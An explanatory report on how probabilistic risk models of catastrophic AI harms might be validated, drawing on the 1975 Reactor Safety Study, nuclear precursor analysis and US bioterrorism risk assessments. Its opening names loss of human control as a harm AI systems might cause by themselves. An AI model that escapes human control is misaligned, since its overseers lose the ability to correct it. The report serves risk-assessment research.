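# Validating probability models of catastrophic AI harms that have never occurred

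## What a risk model claims, and why an event that has not happened cannot test it

A risk model is an explicit account of how a harm could happen, with probabilities and damage estimates for its parts. Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed the technique in the mid-twentieth century. In the last few years, a small number of researchers have begun to apply it to the worst harms that people might cause with advanced AI or that AI systems might cause by themselves: cyberattacks on infrastructure, deliberate epidemics, and loss of human control. Some developers and regulators want to use the resulting estimates to decide which AI systems are safe enough to release. But these catastrophes have not happened, so nobody can check the models against past cases the way an insurer can check a flood-damage model against decades of flood records.

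### One scenario in numbers

A scenario is one specified path from a cause to a harm. For example, criminal groups might use an AI system to attack an electricity grid and black out a region for weeks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), written at the organisation SaferAI, calculates the risk of a scenario by multiplying three quantities: how often someone starts the chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does.

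In an invented example, groups try to black out a power grid 20 times a year. One attempt in ten gets into the grid operator's office network. One in twenty of those reaches the systems that control the grid, and one in ten of those brings the grid down. Multiplying these probabilities gives each attempt a 1-in-2,000 chance of success, so 20 attempts a year give about a 1% annual chance of a blackout. If a blackout costs $5 billion, the expected damage is $50 million a year.

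To see how much of this risk comes from AI, the modeller repeats the calculation for attackers without it. If they make 10 attempts a year, each with a 1-in-5,000 chance of success, the chance of a successful attack is about 0.2% a year and the expected loss is $10 million a year. The difference between the two results is due to uplift, the increase AI causes in the number of attempts, their chance of success or the damage they do. In this example, AI doubles the number of attempts and multiplies the chance of success by 2.5, so the risk rises fivefold.

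The $50 million is an average. In about ninety-nine years out of a hundred, this scenario would cause no damage, and in the remaining one it would cause $5 billion. Past incidents may provide a few of the model's inputs. For the rest, modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Where historical data are scarce or missing, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use bands about an order of magnitude wide instead of a single figure. The blackout's probability, for example, might be given as 0.3% to 3% a year.

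### Why anyone wants the number

Part of the demand comes from regulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to model each "systemic risk" from their most advanced AI models, and then to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. In the Code, "modelling" means setting out the pathways by which a risk might materialise, which doesn't require numbers. Companies can give the estimate either as a percentage range with a sum in euros or as a word such as "moderate".

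The method must be "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, without specifying a method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what would qualify. The duties fall on the few companies with the most capable systems. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of these companies (statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Enforcement of the underlying law was due to start on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

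A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which a developer or regulator must act. In practice, most AI companies have set their thresholds in terms of capability, because they can measure what an AI system can do. Risk tiers under the Code must also refer to capabilities, and may include estimates of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 instead defines "catastrophic risks" in terms of harm. Jackson and colleagues summarise these as risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

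Capability test scores don't measure harm in deaths or dollars, so *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats them as inputs to a risk model and never as its output. Getting from a score to a probability of 50 deaths takes assumptions about who would attack, how often, against which targets, and what the defenders would do. Anyone who applies a threshold stated as harm relies on such assumptions, even if they are unwritten. Writing them down is better, but it raises the question of whether they are sound.

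### Validation, calibration and consistency

Validation means gathering evidence on whether a risk model is accurate enough for a stated use. Suppose the blackout model overstates the risk by a factor of ten. It may still rank three possible defences correctly, which is all a grid operator needs if it can fund only one of them. But a regulator who must decide whether the risk is above or below one in 200 a year would get the wrong answer from the same model. Jackson and colleagues accept that a risk model can be sufficient for one purpose and inadequate for another.

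A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A weather forecaster collects hundreds in a year, but the blackout model produces only one. If its 1% annual probability is correct, we would expect about one blackout per century.

Internal consistency is much easier to check than accuracy. A modeller can confirm that the arithmetic is right, that a more skilled attacker always has a better chance of success, and that the most important steps stay the most important when a different group of experts supplies the inputs. These checks are worth doing, but they don't establish accuracy. If the model assumes 20 attempts on the grid a year and the true number is 2, its answer is ten times too high, even though every step still follows from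 the one before and the ranking of the steps does not change.

Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws partly on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, describe a dilemma. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the model exists to help prevent those outcomes, so waiting for them defeats its purpose. The participants did not resolve this. They added that near misses, the obvious substitute, are poorly documented, and that poor data make comparison with the past difficult even in cybersecurity.

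Companies that follow the European Commission's Code must leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. In setting that margin, they must consider, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", but there is no such history for AI catastrophes.

Numerical predictions are still useful for harms that occur every year in large numbers, such as ordinary online fraud. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is very hard to refute, whereas flat yearly damage figures would count against a model that predicts a tenfold rise. Numbers help much less with the blackout. If its probability rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% a year, the damage figures would most likely be zero both before and after the rise.

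### How little a quiet year reveals

Suppose one model puts the probability of the blackout at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. With a threshold of one in 200 (0.5%), they lead to opposite decisions. If some years then pass without a blackout, we can calculate the probability of that under each model. The ratio of the two probabilities (the likelihood ratio) measures how strongly those years favour the lower figure.

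| Years without the event | Probability if the risk is 0.1% a year | Probability if the risk is 1% a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 1.05 |
| 30 | 97.0% | 74.0% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 2.5 |
| 331 | 71.8% | 3.6% | 20 |

A ratio of 1.05 is very weak evidence. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely would, after five years without the event, give the lower-risk model a probability of 51%. Reaching a ratio of 20, which most people would call strong evidence, would take about 330 years without the event. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unrealistic for AI because attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. A year without the event in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the AI systems of 2027.

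Years without a catastrophe do count against very high risk estimates. If a model puts the risk at 50% a year and five years pass without a catastrophe, the model is probably wrong, because the chance of that under the model is only about 3%. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that the absence of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. But such a bound doesn't help much when the dispute is between 0.1% and 1%.

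Statisticians have a shortcut for such bounds, called the rule of three. If an event did not occur in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability, p, is roughly 3/n. This is because the probability of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but warns that zero events do not show that a drug is harmless, and that readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. That question is serious for AI misuse because an attacker who used an AI system has no reason to tell anybody.

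This rule requires 300 years without an event to lower the upper limit to 1% a year, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Five years are too few for the rule to be accurate, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45% a year, which is not an estimate of the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, in drug safety, the rule can make a side effect nobody saw seem more common than it is.

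Counting attempts instead of years helps a little. The blackout scenario has 100 failed attempts in five years, so the upper limit on the probability that a single attempt succeeds is 3%. These observations are compatible with the model's estimate of 0.05%, but also with a probability sixty times as high.

### The chance that the model itself is wrong

Everything so far concerns two rival figures for the same scenario, but a model can also be wrong in its construction. It may leave out a path to the harm, rest on a mistaken theory or contain a slip in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe on being told that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. Their answer starts from what the figure means. It is the probability of the catastrophe on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Write X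 for the catastrophe and A for "the model is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report with the low figure supplies only P(X|A). Suppose a developer's model puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The sound case contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the flawed case contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the stated risk, and nine-tenths of it comes from the possible flaw. Further work on the inputs would barely help, because even if it lowered the stated figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

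Retractions of biomedical papers suggest that a 1% chance of a serious flaw may not be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of these papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this range as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider is an American particle accelerator. Before it started running, an influential analysis put the annual risk that it would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth at below two in a billion. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

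The argument had a gap. It was based on the survival of the Earth and the stars under constant bombardment by cosmic rays, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, whatever the odds were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, under one in a trillion a year, so the flaw was harmless, but the experts everyone relied on had missed it. The same selection effect further weakens the evidence from quiet years for any catastrophe that would leave no survivors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at a later collider. At that level, only the second term of the formula matters.

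Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flawed model might as easily overstate a risk as understate it. Their argument works only where the stated risk is tiny, because then almost any alternative is higher. For AI, this makes it a strong objection to a developer who justifies a release with a risk of one in a million. It applies very little to a model that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% a year, since a flaw there could well mean that the model exaggerates the danger.

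The formula's weaker point is arguably the term P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the model is wrong. Nobody knows its value, as the paper acknowledges. The one in a thousand used above is an assumption, and if it were one in a million, the correction would vanish. The formula therefore does not give a better estimate, but it does show that a very low figure needs support from outside the model that produced it. A second, independent argument is one form of support. If two models each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and those flaws are independent, the chance that both models are flawed is one in 10,000. Independence is hard to assume in this field because few experts know both AI and the harm in question, and modellers are likely to consult the same ones.

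### Partial checks

Such support has to come from things people can observe now. For instance, the blackout model implies about two break-ins to the office network every year, which an operator could count. Between them, Ord and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues suggest most of the checks that researchers have since tried or proposed.

- A near miss, or precursor, is an event that completes part of the path to a catastrophe and then stops, and analysts can compare the number of such events with the number that the model implies, as they did for nuclear reactors.
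- An intermediate indicator is something observable before any catastrophe, such as a test score or an attack count, and forecasters who predict it can learn within a year or two whether they were right.
- A backtest compares a model's predictions with events already on record, such as known cases of criminals using AI.
- Component validation tests one step or parameter by experiment, for example by giving novices a laboratory task with and without an AI system's help.
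- Independent estimates of the same risk, from separate teams or methods, show how far the answer depends on who produced it.
- Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs or structure to see how far its output moves, and SaferAI's researchers have applied it to their models of cyberattacks.

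## The 1975 reactor safety study, checked against near misses

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem half a century ago. A power reactor can release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel core melts. By 1975, large American power reactors had run for a combined 200 years or so without a meltdown. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. At that limit, the 100 reactors that planners expected by 1980 could average more than one meltdown a year, so the record alone could not show that reactors were safe.

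In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission decided to calculate the probability of serious reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in January 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, that October. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. Rasmussen's team thought the true probability might be up to five times higher or lower.

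### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows the consequences forward. The path splits in two at each question, such as whether the emergency cooling starts or whether the building holds. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system, such as the emergency cooling, and works back to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of several rare faults if any one of them is enough to cause the failure, and multiplies them if all must happen together.

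In an invented example, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both depend on one valve. Each pump fails one time in 50, so both fail one time in 2,500. The valve sticks one time in 1,000. The cooling therefore fails with a probability of about 0.0014, and this sequence of failures causes a meltdown about 1.4 times in a million reactor-years. Analysts can calculate this figure without observing a meltdown, because pumps and valves fail often enough, in power stations and elsewhere, for their failure rates to be measured.

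The multiplication is correct only if the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten came from a flood or a botched repair that disabled both pumps, the chance of losing both would be at least one in 500, five times higher. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and they were the subject of the most heated statistical dispute over the study.

### What the reviewers faulted

The study's executive summary compared the risk from reactors with other dangers. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would occur at one of 100 reactors once in a million years, as often as a meteorite would kill that many. After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, especially its summary, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

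Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the meltdown probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated its uncertainty. They wrote that a factor of five was too small, though they had no better number to offer. They also pointed out that the team had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between reactors.

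The most striking example from Lewis and colleagues concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod failed about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the probability for three is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred also makes the other two fail, the probability is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two bounds and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher, and the team had no evidence for preferring one average to the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". A reader who saw only the final figure would not have known that it depended on this choice.

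The executive summary was by far the most widely read part of the study, and the reviewers called it "a poor description of the contents of the report". It did not convey the full consequences of an accident or the uncertainty in the probabilities, and people had misused it to argue about whether reactors were acceptable.

Yet the review group thought event trees and fault trees were sound methods, and wanted the NRC to use them more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply them well enough to be confident that the risk was far below the limit set by experience. Some in the industry thought the review was too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a defence of the study based on earlier work by EPRI, the utilities' research institute, argued that the study had probably overstated the risk, and at worst had understated it by less than a factor of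 four.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the commission's response. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

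Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk, while regulators worried most about a large pipe suddenly rupturing. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Lewis group complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the team's finding. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation.

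The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supported the study's account of the main sources of danger, but it counted against the overall estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors ran for about 430 reactor-years between 1969 and 1979, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of a meltdown in that time. One accident can't settle whether the estimate was too low, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Still, the study would have worked well for ranking safety measures, but there was reason to doubt any comparison of its total probability with a threshold.

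### How the precursor programme works

The Lewis group had also recommended that the NRC use the study's methods to analyse near misses as they occurred. The Accident Sequence Precursor programme began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in June 1979. It used the reports that plant operators file with the NRC when equipment fails or something unusual happens.

To select events, Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, started with about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They looked for unusual disturbances, such as a total loss of outside electricity, and for failures of the systems meant to handle them. They examined 529 reports closely and kept 169 as precursors.

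Next, the analysts assign a failure probability of 1 in the event tree to anything that failed during the event, such as a broken pump, however reliable it usually is. Everything else keeps its ordinary failure probability. They then use the tree to calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the probability that the event would have ended in core damage given what had already gone wrong.

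Finally, they add up the conditional probabilities of all the events and divide by the reactor-years in which the events occurred. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the conditional probabilities and T is the number of reactor-years, then:

estimated frequency of core damage = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Suppose, in an invented example, that a group of reactors has three near misses in 500 reactor-years.

- One plant loses its main water supply and its emergency pumps don't start. A last backup works, but it fails one time in 100. The conditional probability is 0.01.
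- At another plant, a routine test reveals that the emergency pumps have been dead for a tenth of a year. Nothing happened in that time, but a plant loses its main water supply about once a year, so the analyst counts a tenth of such a loss. Multiplying by the backup's failure rate gives 0.001.
- A third plant loses outside electricity and one of its diesel generators fails. The remaining equipment would fail one time in 1,000, which again gives 0.001.

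Dividing the sum, 0.012, by 500 reactor-years gives 2.4 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or about one meltdown in 42,000 reactor-years. An analyst who counted only meltdowns would have found none, and could have set only an upper limit of 0.6% per reactor-year.

How long a fault goes unnoticed has a large effect on the estimated probability. In June 1980 a reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama failed to shut down properly when the operators tried to insert the control rods. The analysts gave this event a conditional probability of only about 3 in 10,000, mainly because the system had passed a test shortly before.

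### An estimate up to ninety times higher

For 1969 to 1979, Minarick and Kukielka estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure. (Severe core damage is a slightly broader category than a core melt, which may explain a little of the gap.)

Three events made up most of the total. Three Mile Island contributed about half, since the damage had occurred there and the conditional probability was therefore 1. The second event was a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry that burned through the cables controlling much of the safety equipment. The third was in 1978, when the Rancho Seco plant in California lost power to many of its instruments after a worker dropped a light bulb into a control panel.

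The report's foreword and preface warned that the estimate might be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge, who wrote the preface, asked whether anyone could say if, in early 1979, the country should have expected such an accident every 4 years or every 100 years.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry group that utilities founded after Three Mile Island, reassessed the main events and concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. According to *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), INPO objected that the event trees did not match the actual equipment, that some of the failures were irrelevant, and that the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising.

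Dividing by thirty gives 0.06 to 0.15 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is again close to the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate. But part of the reduction came from INPO answering a different question. It counted reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the near misses from 1979 to 1982, and it assumed that repairs made after the accidents had worked. This might produce a fair forecast for the repaired reactors, but it can't show that the earlier estimate was wrong about the years it covered, when a core had melted.

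The objection about operators is stronger. The programme assumed that operators would restore a failed system nine times in ten if they could do so quickly from the control room, and half the time if they had to go to the equipment. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) noted in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* that these figures were judgments. Operators improvised a way to keep the core cool at Browns Ferry in 1975, but they made matters worse at Three Mile Island. Two such cases hardly justify a general adjustment for operators' actions, whether up or down.

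Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, reported that the analysts had revised their estimate to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 after the criticism. The risk models published by then for individual plants averaged about 0.3 per 1,000. He judged the two figures "not inconsistent" once the three worst events were left out, assuming that repairs had made them unlikely to recur. Novak similarly told a licensing appeal board, in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, that changes the NRC had already required should remove about 85% of the estimated risk.

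This agreement is weak evidence, because almost any estimate will fall if an analyst removes the worst events after seeing them. The preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was a fairer test. It was about 0.25 per 1,000, near the average of the plant models, but it depended on only eight events with a conditional probability above one in 1,000, and Minogue warned against drawing strong conclusions from the fall. Both figures were five or six times higher than the *Reactor Safety Study*'s, at or beyond the upper end of the range Rasmussen's team had allowed.

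### The accident record since

The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. If the *Reactor Safety Study*'s probability had applied to all of them, we would expect one meltdown. There have been three major accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three cores melted at Fukushima, so five have melted in total.

The right number depends on the question. The study covered American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling. Chernobyl had a Soviet design with different physics, so critics of the comparison leave it out. The three Fukushima reactors were light-water reactors of an American type, but one tsunami disabled them all, so their failures were not independent. The table gives results for several ways of counting, with rounded reactor-years.

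| What counts | Number seen | Reactor-years | Number expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Accidents at light-water reactors | 2 | 16,000 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |

The first row's probability treats the three Fukushima cores as separate accidents, so it overstates the evidence against the study. The other rows are compatible with the study's figure, but also with a risk several times higher. Every count used here gives an observed rate between 2.5 and 5 times the study's figure. Including earlier or smaller accidents, such as the partial fuel melts at the gas-cooled reactors of Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, could raise the rate further.

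Rasmussen's team had warned against multiplying its figure by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because it expected later designs to be safer. Fukushima exposed a different weakness in the team's study, which had concluded that earthquakes and other outside events added little to the risk. The Lewis group had said in 1978 that it was not convinced of this.

The first precursor estimate did worse as a forecast. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. Even at a rate of 1.7 per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of that would be about one in 2,000. Either the estimate was too high from the start or the repairs after Three Mile Island worked, and we can't tell which from the absence of meltdowns. The chance of such a clean record was about 32% under the 1980–81 estimate and about 80% under the *Reactor Safety Study*, so we can't use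 the record to choose between those two either.

### Where observation stops

A precursor estimate is part observation and part calculation. The operators did lose their main water supply, and the pumps were not working. But the probability that such failures lead to core damage comes from an event tree, the same kind of model that the near misses are supposed to check. Minogue concluded that the farther along the tree a step lies, the more its probability depends on extrapolation, so the frequency of core damage, the programme's most famous result, was also its least reliable.

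In the invented example, suppose the last backup really fails one time in 10 instead of one in 100. The three near misses would be the same, but the correct estimate would be about nine times higher. The backup was needed only once and it worked, which barely helps distinguish the two rates because the chance of that was 99% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one. If the original risk model also used one in 100, it would agree with the precursor estimate and both would be wrong.

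Near misses are much better at testing how often a path begins. If a model implies one loss of the main water supply per reactor-year, there should be about 500 such losses in 500 reactor-years, and a count of 2,000 would refute it. Minarick and Kukielka could make this kind of comparison, and most of their frequencies for first failures and for failures of whole safety systems were within a factor of ten of the *Reactor Safety Study*'s. Even for these comparisons the data were sparse, and they derived the failure rate of one emergency water system from only eight events.

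Near misses can also reveal accident paths that the modellers left out. Minogue thought that Rancho Seco, where the reactor cooled too fast after its instruments failed, arguably belonged to a class of accident that earlier risk models had not treated. Most of the other precursors followed known paths, though often through component failures that nobody had listed. Basin and colleagues, who worked for the same contractor as Minarick and Kukielka but on a separate team, recommended using the method to rank events and treating the overall frequency as a rough indicator of past performance.

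### What made the check possible

The programme depended on a record that few industries have. American plant operators had a legal duty to report failures in a set form from mid-1975, and had filed comparable reports before then. Without that duty, a fall in the number of recorded near misses might only mean that operators had stopped reporting them. The totals also depend on the cut-off for including an event. *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the sequel for 1980 and 1981, lists 58 events in two years, compared with 169 in the previous eleven. Forester's volume of the same title, for 1982 and 1983, lists 109, including any with a conditional probability of at least one in a million. These totals can't establish a trend unless the same cut-off is applied to all of them.

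The analysts could also calculate rates per reactor-year, because they knew how many reactors were running and for how long. The reactors changed slowly enough for a failure in 1971 to be informative about 1979. However, differences between plants were already a problem, and each major repair made some of the older data obsolete.

Above all, reactor engineers knew which accident they were trying to prevent and the physical steps that led to it. Jackson and colleagues point out that people can specify and bound the ways a reactor can fail, but not the ways a general-purpose AI system can fail in open-ended settings. Anyone analyzing near misses in tests of AI agents therefore has to decide which catastrophe an event could have led to before estimating how close it came.

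## US bioterrorism risk assessments and the outside reviews of them

The event trees in the *Reactor Safety Study* assume that failures are random. Norman Rasmussen, who directed the study, warned in 1976 that this assumption was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, quotes his warning in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). Thirty years after Rasmussen's warning, the Department of Homeland Security used an event tree to assess bioterrorism, where many of the steps are human decisions. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment is the closest official precedent for models of AI misuse. Terrorists had never caused an epidemic on the scale the department feared, and any who tried would adapt to the country's defences.

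### A ranking of 28 agents

A presidential directive of April 2004 required a new assessment every two years to guide spending on biodefence. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio, to produce the first one, which appeared in 2006. It covered 27 natural pathogens and a drug-resistant form of anthrax, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

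The tree starts with how often a terrorist group begins an attack. Later branches cover which target and pathogen the group chooses, whether it obtains the pathogen, and other steps. The sixteenth and last stage is whether further attacks follow. Dozens of experts on biological weapons supplied the probabilities, and separate computer models estimated how many people would fall ill or die at the end of each path. A pathogen's risk is the sum of the risks of all the paths that involve it.

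The department reported each agent's risk as a percentage of the total for all 28, not as a number of deaths. If one agent scored 30 and another 10, readers could tell that the first agent's modeled risk was three times the second's, but not whether the model implied ten deaths a year or ten thousand. This satisfied White House staff, who wanted to know which agents to prepare for first.

### The 2008 review and the department's reply

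At the request of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), a committee of the National Research Council (NRC, not the Nuclear Regulatory Commission) reviewed the assessment. Its report, *A Call for Change*, published in September 2008, recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. The department had seen a draft in January and responded in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). It accepted most of the committee's conclusions but disputed the four recommendations and the alleged mathematical errors on which the overall verdict rested. It also complained that the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report. The committee said it had changed its mind after receiving the full assessment.

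Some of the dispute was about complexity. For each step, the experts had given a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single one, and the committee thought this pointless. If an expert thinks a step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the chance that the step happens in the next attack is 20%, and a calculation of average risk needs only the 20%. The department replied that the distributions showed officials how uncertain the results were, and that without them officials would have taken a simple ranking of the agents as sound.

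The department had the stronger argument. The Lewis group had criticised Rasmussen's team for understating its uncertainty, and averages alone would have hidden the uncertainty altogether. Still, a range from experts who have never seen such an attack shows only how unsure they feel, and nobody had checked whether these ranges were wide enough.

The committee also objected to the simulation of contagious disease because it needed data that did not exist for any pathogen on the list. For smallpox, the model followed every possible route of transmission, and the committee called the resulting precision "illusory" in the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The department answered that the committee had mistakenly examined a proposal for the 2008 update, and that the 2006 assessment had used this type of simulation for only six of the 28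 agents. If so, the criticism applies to a much smaller part of the 2006 results than its wording suggests.

The committee wrote that mathematical mistakes had corrupted the results. The department admitted one, in the formula for the expected number of attacks. It said the mistake changed the absolute risk by a factor of two but did not affect the results, because they were relative. If doubling the expected number of attacks leaves every score unchanged, however, the scores can't be tested against the total number of real attacks. Relative scores may be enough to decide which vaccine to buy first, but they can't show whether the vaccine is worth its price or whether the risk is above a threshold. The committee thought decision makers needed some sense of the size of the absolute risk, though it did not ask for precise figures.

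In support of the event tree, the department also cited a simpler analysis it had run alongside it, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. But the department ran both as part of one project, so the same mistaken belief, such as one about which pathogens terrorists can obtain, could easily have entered both.

### Attackers who change their plans

The committee's most important objection was to the fixed probabilities that experts had given for terrorists' choice of each target and pathogen. It argued that the analysis should derive these probabilities instead of taking them as inputs, because terrorists watch the defences and pick whatever serves their aims.

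Parnell and colleagues, who served on the committee, illustrate this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a very small expected death toll, and officials would have dismissed the risk.

The illustration proves less than it seems to, because if terrorists are certain to attack one of 1,000 equally attractive buildings, one in 1,000 is the correct probability for each building, and the 1,000 small risks add up to the full risk. Small probabilities are a problem only if officials look at each path by itself, or if the experts underrate the paths that terrorists find most attractive. The department said that its intelligence analysts had considered what terrorists want and how they decide.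 That is a fair answer as long as the defences stay as they were when the analysts gave their figures, but not if the government builds a new defence and the analysts don't update their figures.

Suppose that terrorists can take route A or route B. Of every 100 attempts, 80 use route A, which succeeds 10% of the time, and 20 use route B, which succeeds 8% of the time. Each success kills 1,000 people. The government then blocks route A completely.

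| Per 100 attempts | Before the defence | Route A blocked, choices fixed | Route A blocked, all attackers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by route A | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Attempts by route B | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Expected successes | 9.6 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Expected deaths | 9,600 | 1,600 | 8,000 |

In a model where attackers' choices are fixed, the defence cuts the risk by 83%, because four-fifths of the attackers keep trying a route that no longer works. If those attackers all switch to another route, the risk falls by only 17%. If half switch and the rest give up, it falls by 50%.

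Assuming that attackers' choices are fixed can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. Say the same money could buy a treatment that halves deaths on both routes, saving 4,800 lives per 100 attempts. Blocking route A would save 8,000 lives if attackers never switched routes, but only 1,600 if they did, a third as many as the treatment. Officials therefore need to know how attackers would respond even if they only want to set priorities and don't need absolute figures.

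### What would show whether attackers switch

Counting attempts could quickly show whether attackers switch to route B after the defence is introduced, whereas counting successful attacks would be slow. Suppose that ten attempts a year come to light beforehand, two of them by route B. In the year after the defence is introduced, there should be about two attempts by route B if choices are fixed and about ten if everyone switches. Assuming that the attempts are independent, a count of eight would be about 130 times as likely if everyone switches as if choices are fixed.

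Analysts would have to count the attempts on route B rather than its share of all attempts, because that share also rises if attackers on route A give up. They would also need to know that the police had not started watching route B more closely. Bioterrorism plots are far rarer than ten a year, so this test suits frequent crimes such as fraud or hacking much better.

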